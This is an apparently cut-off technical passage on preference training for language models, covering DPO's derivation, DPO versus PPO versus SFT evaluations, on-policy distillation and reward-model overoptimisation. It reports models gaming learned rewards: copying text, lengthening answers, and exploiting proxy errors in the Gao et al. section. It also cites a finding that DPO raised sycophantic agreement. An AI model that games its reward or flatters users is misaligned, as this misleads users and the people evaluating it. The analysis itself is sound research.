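Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither new samples nor a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the tilted target:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is therefore β times its log ratio under the optimal policy, plus a constant for the prompt. Nobody can calculate that constant, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the constant cancels:

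r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log [π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

The final step replaces the unknown π* with the policy being trained and puts this difference into the reward model's loss. Writing ℓ(y) for the policy's log ratio, the loss for one comparison is

L_DPO = −log [1 / (1 + e^−β(ℓ(y_chosen) − ℓ(y_rejected)))]

At the β = 1 target, the log ratios of C and A are 2.06 and −0.94. They differ by 3, as the rewards do, so the policy implies that people prefer C to A 95% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues prove that using β times a log ratio as the reward can still express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward could, because every reward function differs from one of this form only by a constant for each prompt.

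A gradient step on one comparison moves the policy in the direction

β × w × [∇log π(y_chosen|x) − ∇log π(y_rejected|x)]

where w is the probability that the policy's implied scores give to the wrong choice. At the start every log ratio is zero, so w is 0.5. At the target, w is 0.05 for a comparison that C wins and 0.95 for one that A wins. Out of 100 comparisons, C wins about 95 and A wins about 5, so the pushes in the two directions cancel and training stops. When Rafailov and colleagues removed w, the model could degenerate.

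### What DPO shares with SFT

DPO's training procedure resembles SFT more than PPO. It raises and lowers log-probabilities on a fixed dataset, without generating responses during training or using a value network, and it can use reference-model probabilities computed once in advance.

Plain SFT on chosen responses trains the policy to imitate the winners, while DPO also uses the losers and trains it towards the tilted target. With accurate Bradley–Terry comparisons, DPO can raise C's probability from 0.05 to 0.39 at β = 1, whereas one round of SFT on the winners of pairs could at most double the initial 0.05.

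DPO can also make the chosen response less likely. Suppose training halves C's probability and cuts A's to a quarter of its original value. The difference between their log ratios is then 0.69, and the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.41, even though both responses have become less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may never have been compared. Yang, whose work on DPO's limits is discussed below, cites earlier findings that even preferred responses can end up with almost no probability.

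Other methods use the same inverted formula with a reward model. One of them, REBEL (2024), fits β times the difference in log ratios to the difference in reward scores by least squares. Zhang shows that this kind of regression has the same target as reward-weighted SFT but needs no exponential weights.

### When does DPO miss the penalised optimum?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the penalised optimum gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

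log [π_ref(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)] > −[r(x,y_chosen) − r(x,y_rejected)] / β

For C and A, the left side is log(0.05/0.60), or −2.48. At β = 1 the right side is −3, so the condition holds. At β = 2 the right side is −1.5, so the condition fails, and the target gives C a probability of only 0.16 and A 0.43, even though people would choose C over A 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy can lower the DPO loss while still favouring the rejected response, because the loss depends on improvement relative to the reference. The gradient also weakens as the policy improves, so training may stall while the policy still favours the rejected response.

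But failing this condition does not by itself distinguish DPO from penalised reinforcement learning because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the penalised optimum also favours the rejected response in such cases. DPO's derivation does not require C to be more likely than A. At β = 2, the penalised optimum's log ratios for the two differ by 1.5, which DPO multiplies by β to get the correct reward difference of 3. The condition is better read as a test of whether the penalty is weak enough for the penalised optimum to rank responses as people do.

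Their remedy adds a margin to the DPO loss that pushes preferred responses above rejected ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, from 28.9% to 32.6%. The margin may well be useful, but it changes the objective, so the gain does not show that DPO had failed to optimise the original one.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, find genuine mismatches when a network is too limited to represent what it has to learn. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training:

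| What the networks can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| True reward and optimal policy | Both methods reach the optimum |
| True reward only | A reward model followed by reinforcement learning gives the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| Optimal policy only | DPO reaches the optimum; the two-stage method can do worse |
| Neither | Equal if both networks can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

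They tested the two middle cases with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. DPO used new pairs drawn during training. Reinforcement learning did better than DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, but DPO did better when the whole policy could be trained and only the last layers of the reward model could.

A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy has to choose each token before the rest exists, so its log ratio for that token must account for the rewards of all possible continuations. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which part of the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 92. This advantage depends on a fitting method that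 looks for solutions with few active features, which ordinary reward model training does not explicitly do. But in their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, an ordinary reward model still judged responses better than a DPO model did as the data became scarcer.

### Why can sampling help if it adds no information?

A reward model learns about preferences only from human comparisons, and its scores for new responses add no new human judgments. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that fitting a reward model can therefore lose information about people's preferences but not add any, and that sampling from the policy cannot restore what is lost.

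They also prove that the two routes have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of scores. The best-fitting scores are then the same in both cases, and optimising a policy for those scores recovers the policy that expressed them. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the optimum.

SPIN uses a person's demonstration as the chosen response and the policy's own sample as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues show that, with a linear loss, its expected gradient equals that of SFT, because ∇log π averages to zero over a policy's own samples.

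Yet methods that sample and score during training had usually performed better in practice. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained every policy with DPO so that the choice of algorithm would not affect the comparison. The offline version trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online version, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranked 25 samples per prompt, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and had one extra layer.

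GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 posts. The online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used fewer comparisons. Extra gradient steps did not explain the gap. Without any new human labels, online training also improved a policy that had already completed offline DPO. The experiment isolates the effect of the source of the training pairs, but it does not test PPO. The online version also sampled only once, from the starting policy, instead of after every update.

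Swamy and colleagues then examined several possible explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Closeness to the reference could not be the whole explanation, because both versions used the same regulariser. Nor did the reward model need more varied data, since online training still improved the offline DPO policy when all the original comparisons came from the SFT policy and GPT-4o chose the winners.

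Reward models generalised better to new responses than the scores implied by DPO. But they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons like those they had trained on, so the question became why they learned better from the same data.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is easier to learn than writing. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. If a simple reward model fits the comparisons, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search all policies. On this account, reinforcement learning is a practical way to narrow the search, although it adds no information.

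Three results support this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size. The online advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point for two-word summaries, where writing should be little harder than judging. It disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a person's summary. A judge would need to know that summary to score accurately, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

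### Objections and later tests

The last two results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could not see the person's summary, so it may have failed to learn a useful ranking. Swamy and colleagues' theory also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough comparisons, but they saw no sign of this and suggest that the dataset was too small.

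*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that DPO's implied scores generalise worse because they rely more on superficial cues from individual tokens. It disputes that the difficulty of writing correct answers is the cause. For example, a policy could raise a correct answer's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ while leaving a wrong answer at 10⁻¹⁰. Its log ratios would rank the correct answer first, although the policy would almost never write that answer. The paper's explanation fits the higher accuracy of Swamy and colleagues' reward models but gives a different reason for it.

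Judging can also be hard to learn. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to judge its own responses became only a slightly better judge, and using it as the reward model did not improve the policy. The paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy. Judges built from a 32-billion-parameter model improved the small policy if they had trained on that policy's responses. Those trained on other models' responses did not improve it, even though they too had become more accurate on responses like the ones they trained on.

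*Aletheia* (2026) compared offline DPO with online GRPO for training models to judge computer programs. GRPO's lead in best-of-n performance narrowed from 23.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 6.7 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. This is further evidence that fresh samples help, especially for small models. The comparison does not test the information puzzle, though, because checkable rewards provide new information about each response.

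Developers can also refresh the comparisons only occasionally. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites studies in which DPO performed much better when each round used new pairs from the updated policy. If people label those pairs, the labels add information. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that such methods are limited by what the policy produces, so they are better at reshaping existing behaviour than at adding new behaviour.

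### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, which Tang and Munos used to compare KL gradients, trains a student model on its own responses by minimising KL(student ‖ teacher). The teacher supplies next-token probabilities at every position, so the student learns from its own responses, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token, as in SFT. In ordinary distillation, the student instead imitates responses that the teacher wrote.

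*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) explains that the teacher's log-probability minus the student's acts as an advantage for each sampled token. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1, the advantage is 1.39 when the teacher gives it 0.4 and −2.30 when the teacher gives it 0.01.

*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) connects this method to the penalised objective by adding and subtracting log π_ref:

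KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − average of log [π_teacher / π_ref] over the student's samples

Minimising this divergence is the same as penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1 and log(π_teacher/π_ref) as the reward. If the teacher is exactly the tilted target from an earlier run, its log ratio is that run's r/β minus a constant, so distillation has the same optimum as that run. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) proves that, if the student also starts from such a teacher's reference model, its first update points in the same direction as the reinforcement learning update. Human judgments reach the student only if the teacher has already learned them, so distillation can pass on the result of an earlier run but cannot replace that run.

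Developers can also aim beyond the teacher by multiplying its log ratio by a number λ greater than 1, as *D²-OPD* (2026) describes. If the teacher is the β = 2 target in the A, B and C example, λ = 2 gives exactly the β = 1 target, raising C's probability from 0.16 to 0.39. This also multiplies any errors in the teacher's log ratio.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards a student model using the log ratio of the probabilities that a different model, the teacher, assigns to text after and before reinforcement learning. This reward is reliable only on text where the teacher's change is meaningful for the student. If the KL penalty is too weak, the student can start producing text that is very unlikely under both versions of the teacher, where the log ratio is mostly noise. If the penalty is too strong, the student cannot follow the teacher's change.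 The best coefficient varied across teacher–student pairs.

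## Which method produces outputs that people prefer?

In most published evaluations, people preferred models trained against a reward model to models trained only by supervised learning. In the best-known ones, however, the two models learned from different labels, so the results mix the effect of the method with the effect of the data. Fewer studies used the same human comparisons for both methods. In two that did, further supervised training on the chosen responses did not clearly improve the model, while PPO improved it substantially.

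### The 2019 summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 60,000 comparisons to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) or news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). Their supervised baseline was the same GPT-2 after fine-tuning on the datasets' own reference summaries. For each pairing, three labelers compared summaries of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided each winner:

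| Opponent of the reward-trained model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 97% to 3% | 80% to 20% |
| Supervised training, then reward training | 80% to 20% | 74% to 26% |
| Reference summaries | 96% to 4% | 84% to 16% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% to 55% | 40% to 60% |

The reward-trained model had mostly learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Simply taking the first three sentences of the text, with no training, beat the supervised baseline by 97% to 3% for Reddit posts and 89% to 11% for news. The reward-trained model's large win over supervised training therefore mainly reflects these labelers' preference for copied text over GPT-2's paraphrases.

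The model varied what it copied. About 78% of its news summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% did when the article opened with a preamble such as "Winner:". GPT-2 without fine-tuning also skipped these preambles, so the model may not have learned this from the reward.

Copying had a real advantage, since a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. The researchers read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted those whose statements the text supported:

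| Model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reward-trained | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The supervised models often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false. The labeling instructions penalised inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, so labelers tended to prefer copied sentences, and training reinforced copying. Ziegler's team also suspected that labelers checked for copying instead of checking facts because it is much quicker. That would help explain why even the summaries written by people lost.

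The supervised baseline had far more labels than the 60,000 used for reinforcement learning, because it learned from the full set of reference summaries. But the judges disliked those summaries, so even a perfect imitation would have lost. The baseline scored higher on word overlap with the references (ROUGE), averaging 31.1 against 28.7 on news. The judges came from the same pool of workers who had supplied the training comparisons. Ziegler's team warned that the judges' approval shows only that the model fits their judgments, not that those judgments capture quality.

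### Better labeling and larger models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) repeated the Reddit experiment with larger models and more careful labeling. They trained each labeler, gave regular feedback and answered questions in a shared chat room. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73%.

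The supervised models learned from about 117,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary by its poster. The reward-trained models started from these supervised models and were trained further using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. Judges then compared each model's summaries with the posters' own, so a model that imitated the posters perfectly would score 50%. They preferred the summaries of a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time.

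Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward-trained model received a 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the summaries the posters wrote. The biggest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included.

The reward-trained models wrote longer summaries, so Stiennon's team adjusted for length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner from the models' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then calculated win rates at equal length. The reward-trained models' win rates against the posters' own summaries fell by about 5 points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over its supervised counterpart. The adjustment may remove some real quality along with the bias, because a longer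 summary can be better for covering more.

When two models trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles, which neither had been trained to do, labelers gave the reward-trained model an average of 5.25 out of 7 and the supervised model 4.41. A third model, fine-tuned on reference summaries of news articles, scored 5.40, with summaries about 70% longer than the reward-trained model's. Supervised training therefore did about as well when it had demonstrations of news summarisation.

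Copying the first three sentences of a news article still scored higher than every model. It scored 6.23, compared with 5.54 for the references. From a sample of 143 cases, the researchers examined the 20 where labelers most strongly favoured the copied sentences. In 13 the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information missing from the article, probably because the references were highlights from news sites rather than true summaries. So labelers in 2019 may have had better reasons to prefer copied news text than Ziegler's team feared.

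The reward-trained models again had more human labels. They used all the data the supervised models had, plus comparisons that took thousands of hours of paid labeling. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" acknowledges that a fair test would spend similar labeler time on high-quality demonstrations, but says this was prohibitively expensive. The experiment shows how much comparisons can add to supervised training on summaries that Reddit users had already written. It does not show whether an hour of labeler time improves a model more when spent comparing summaries or writing them.

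### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to those of a supervised fine-tuned model of the same size 73% of the time.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at all three sizes tested (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), and even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. Labelers who had contributed no training data had similar preferences, so the models had not merely learned the tastes of particular workers. These comparisons are between tuned and untuned models, so they provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning produces outputs that people prefer.

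The two models were again trained on unequal sets of labels. The SFT model had only the demonstrations, while InstructGPT also used the rankings that trained its reward model. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, and so contained 6 to 36 pairs. Customers wrote 11% of the prompts for demonstrations, 80% of those for rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning. The main test also used customers' prompts, so part of InstructGPT's lead may come from having trained on more prompts like those in the test.

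Half the demonstrations for prompts written by labelers had 18 tokens or fewer. A model that imitates them will tend to give brief answers, even to customers who want a story or an essay.

More demonstrations would not have helped if they covered the wrong kinds of task. Ouyang's team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT baseline only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27%. Both collections are weighted towards tasks with answers that are easy to score, such as classification, whereas more than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

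### The same comparisons on both sides

A closer test gives both methods the same comparisons and uses SFT on the chosen responses as the baseline. Rafailov and colleagues included this baseline when they introduced DPO. They started from one supervised version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and trained it further on the comparisons from Stiennon's project. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those written by the Reddit posters. At their best settings, DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, while SFT on the chosen summaries was not significantly better than the starting model.

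PPO also trained on unlabeled Reddit posts, but DPO did at least as well without them. The extra posts therefore cannot explain why SFT, which ignores the rejected summaries, did worse.

People judged only some of these models, and SFT on chosen summaries was not one of them. Volunteers preferred PPO's summaries to those of the starting SFT model by 57% to 43%, but 122 judgments are too few to rule out a tie. PPO's lead was much larger when GPT-4 judged the same two models: it won 68% of comparisons, or 73% with a simpler prompt that didn't ask about conciseness.

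Sampling temperature also affects the result. PPO did best at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. When it sampled from its unmodified probabilities, at temperature 1, people preferred its summaries to those it produced at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. Stiennon's team also used temperature 0 for their final human evaluations. Tests at temperature 0 measure the quality of a policy's most likely text more than the quality of its whole distribution, although the penalised objective is defined over the whole distribution.

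Rafailov's team also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dataset of 170,000 conversations with an AI assistant, first using SFT on the chosen replies and then DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the dataset's chosen replies. A publicly available model trained with PPO on the same dataset did no better than the untuned Pythia, so reinforcement learning does not always produce better replies.

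Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran a similar comparison with human judges throughout. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, sampled two responses to each of 10,000 further instructions and had crowdworkers choose between them. Crowdworkers then compared each resulting model with Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions:

| Model | How it used the 10,000 comparisons | Win rate |
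|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | Reward model picks one of 1,024 responses when the model is used | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Reward model picks the best responses, then SFT on them | 45.7% |
| Starting SFT model | Not at all | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | Not at all | 40.7% |
| SFT on chosen responses | Directly | 37.9% |

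Using the same human labels, PPO beat SFT on chosen responses by 17 points, although PPO also trained on 20,000 unlabeled instructions. This is the most direct evidence that the way developers use comparisons matters. The figure for each method has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

SFT on chosen responses scored 6 points below the model it started from. Scores from the automatic judges in the same project did not change, so the safest conclusion is that this training did not help. One possible reason is that the chosen responses were sampled at temperature 1, while the models answered the test at 0.7. The better of two samples at temperature 1 may still be worse than what the model usually writes at 0.7.

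Expert iteration, a form of best-of-n fine-tuning, used the same labels as PPO but gained only about 1 point over the starting model, so the reward model alone does not explain PPO's larger gain. DPO matched PPO when automatic judges both labelled the training data and evaluated the outputs, but Dubois's team did not test DPO with people.

Training on five times as many demonstrations did not help either. Davinci003 had written the Alpaca demonstrations, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have tied with it, at a 50% win rate.

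### Demonstrations from a stronger model

PPO's advantage over SFT in these experiments depends partly on the quality of the demonstrations. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined the effect of demonstration quality with AI-written labels. At the time, developers often used GPT-3.5's answers for supervised training and the stronger GPT-4's judgments for preference training. The preference stage looked very effective, but it was also the first stage to use GPT-4.

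Sharma's team compared two ways of training several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on the same set of prompts. One version of each model had SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the rest. The other had only SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. In most cases, DPO raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone, but SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the two-stage version for every base model. DPO added little or nothing when GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the comparisons.

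The two methods used different labels, but the strongest labels for each came from GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the final test, with the same prompt it had used to choose between training responses. This should have favoured the model trained on its preferences, which makes the success of plain SFT more convincing. Using Claude instead of GPT-4 gave similar results.

In a small simulation with 100 possible responses, a student model improves more from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's responses than from KL-penalised preference training on its own. The teacher's responses cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. SFT uses 500,000 teacher responses, and preference training uses 500,000 pairs of student responses. Preference training still improves the student, but the student almost never produces the best responses, so the comparisons contain little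 information about them. Preference training could overtake SFT if the student sometimes produced responses better than the teacher's.

Sharma's team did not conclude that human comparisons are unnecessary. People may recognise and prefer detailed answers even when they lack the time, knowledge or incentive to write them. Many of InstructGPT's demonstrations were short, which fits this explanation. When a language model does the labeling, however, comparisons lose their cost advantage over written answers, because comparing two long answers can take more computation than writing one.

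Current pipelines often begin with supervised data from strong models. *Olmo 3* tested what a preference stage adds after that, using pairs in which the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Continued SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's scores on every benchmark tested, while DPO on the same pairs produced strong gains in mathematics and programming.

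The two studies started from different kinds of models, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Sharma's. Sharma's team trained base models on GPT-4's answers, which those models had not learned from before. Olmo 3 had already been through extensive supervised training, and its developers say its gains from imitation had saturated. Imitation works well while the teacher's answers are much better than the model's. Once that gap narrows, training on the contrast between good and bad responses can still improve the model when more good examples do not.

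Both sides of the Olmo 3 comparison used the same pairs of responses, so it is a fairer test of method than InstructGPT's. But no person chose between the responses, because the developers assumed that the larger model's were better. The results are also benchmark scores, which measure whether answers are correct rather than whether people like reading them.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then improved both the SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3, but the DPO version finished ahead overall. The two versions scored similarly on tests that the reinforcement learning targeted, so the benefit of DPO was mostly in other skills.

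### Length, judges and the cost of labels

Preference training often makes responses longer, and judges often prefer longer responses. In AlpacaFarm, the starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Picking the best of 16 answers by reward raised the average to 570, and PPO's answers were longer still. The win rates above are not corrected for length. Crowdworkers preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO model to Davinci003 55% of the time, compared with 53% for ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues attribute this surprising result to the fact that they told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a related automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT scored 89% and the PPO model 44%.

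Reward models can overstate people's preference for longer outputs. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether others preferred the edited versions. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training against such a model pushes responses toward being longer than people want. Human judges can partly correct for this, but an automatic judge with the same bias will score the longer responses higher.

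Using a different group of judges gives some protection against rewards that fit only the labelers who supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72% of the time and those of labelers in the remaining group 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the rewards were not specific to individual labelers, but it cannot rule out biases that all the labelers share, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

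People may also like a response because it agrees with them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with what a user says. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Pairs that contrasted a strong model with a weak one led to more sycophantic agreement than pairs judged by GPT, so the increase does not require labelers who reward flattery. Unlike an accuracy test, a test of human preference could count this agreement as an improvement.

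Preference comparisons can be cheap to collect, but reinforcement learning can take much more computation than supervised training. Dubois's team paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 12 times as much computation as training its SFT baseline, though less than 2% of what GPT-3's original training used. Stiennon's team needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning.

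*Balancing the Budget* (2025) considers how to divide a fixed annotation budget between supervised and preference training, and assumes equal engineering costs for both. That assumption suits developers who already have both pipelines. For a small team with access to a strong model's answers, the simpler supervised pipeline may be better value even if people would slightly prefer the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

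## Does the penalty stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model?

The KL penalty only partly stops the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. It limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, which limits both the damage from a faulty reward and the benefit of an accurate one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the penalty worked much like stopping the run early.

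The reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards responses with unusually high scores, which are rare in the training data. Bai and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), noticed that their policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the reward model's data.

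The proxy reward is the learned score, and the gold reward is the standard it stands in for. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

### What a budget of K nats allows

Suppose that scores over the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference can then raise the average score by at most σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof, which also follows from the earlier result that the penalised objective never exceeds β log Z. For any policy and any positive β,

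expected reward − βK ≤ β log Z

For normally distributed rewards with mean μ, β log Z equals μ + σ²/(2β), so

gain over the reference ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every β, and the right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K). Each term then equals σ√(K/2), so their sum is σ√(2K).

A KL of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and 8 nats allows at most four. The bound grows with √KL, as the reward roughly did in Bai and colleagues' training runs. They explained that the policy changed only slightly, and a small change moves the reward in proportion to its size and the KL in proportion to the square of its size. They also guessed that the straight line relating reward to √KL might be an upper bound on the reward, which is correct for normally distributed rewards.

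The proof works for any normally distributed quantity, including the gold reward and its negative. The average gold reward of a policy within K nats of the reference therefore also cannot be more than σ√(2K) below the reference's average. This guarantee is weak, because 10 nats allows a fall of about 4.5 standard deviations.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

Tracking the gold reward with human labels would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

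They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence of best-of-n from the reference has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that a given response outscores. A single sample has a probability density of 1 at u, and the best of n samples has a density of n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the winners. Log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Each further doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats, so 60,000 samples reach only about 10 nats. The formula assumes no ties. The A, B and C example had ties, so best-of-four diverged by 0.50 nats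 there instead of 0.64.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed two simple curves. With d = √KL, the gain over the starting policy was

best-of-n: d × (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The constant a describes how fast quality rises, and b describes how fast exploitation reduces that gain. The paper calls them α and β, but its β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.

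Setting the slope of each curve to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gain is back to zero at twice the peak's distance, which is four times its KL. For reinforcement learning, this happens at 7.4 times the peak's KL. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n would gain most at 6.25 nats, where the gold reward is up by 1.25, and would have no gain left at 25 nats.

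The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. It still predicted the gold reward well when they later ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples.

Averages follow these curves, but single questions do not. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy chose these answers:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
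| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | An explanation of potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 samples, the proxy reward model ranked the right answer first, but it then scored three wrong answers higher. Even the gold reward model scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons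 gave 0.655.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

### Why does the gold reward fall?

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for responses whose noise happens to be high. The gold reward then rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy, equal to the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance, so it rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. For example, if the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, the gold reward rises by two thirds of a point for each point the proxy rises.

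Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar text. This explanation fits the improvement seen with larger reward models, which should extrapolate better.

The experiment cannot show how large the effect is when people provide the labels. The gold model's labels had no noise, and the proxies came from the same GPT-3 family as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its mistakes. The experiment also leaves out errors in the labels. If people choose answers that only look correct, a proxy that matches their choices perfectly will still reward those answers.

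### The penalty as early stopping

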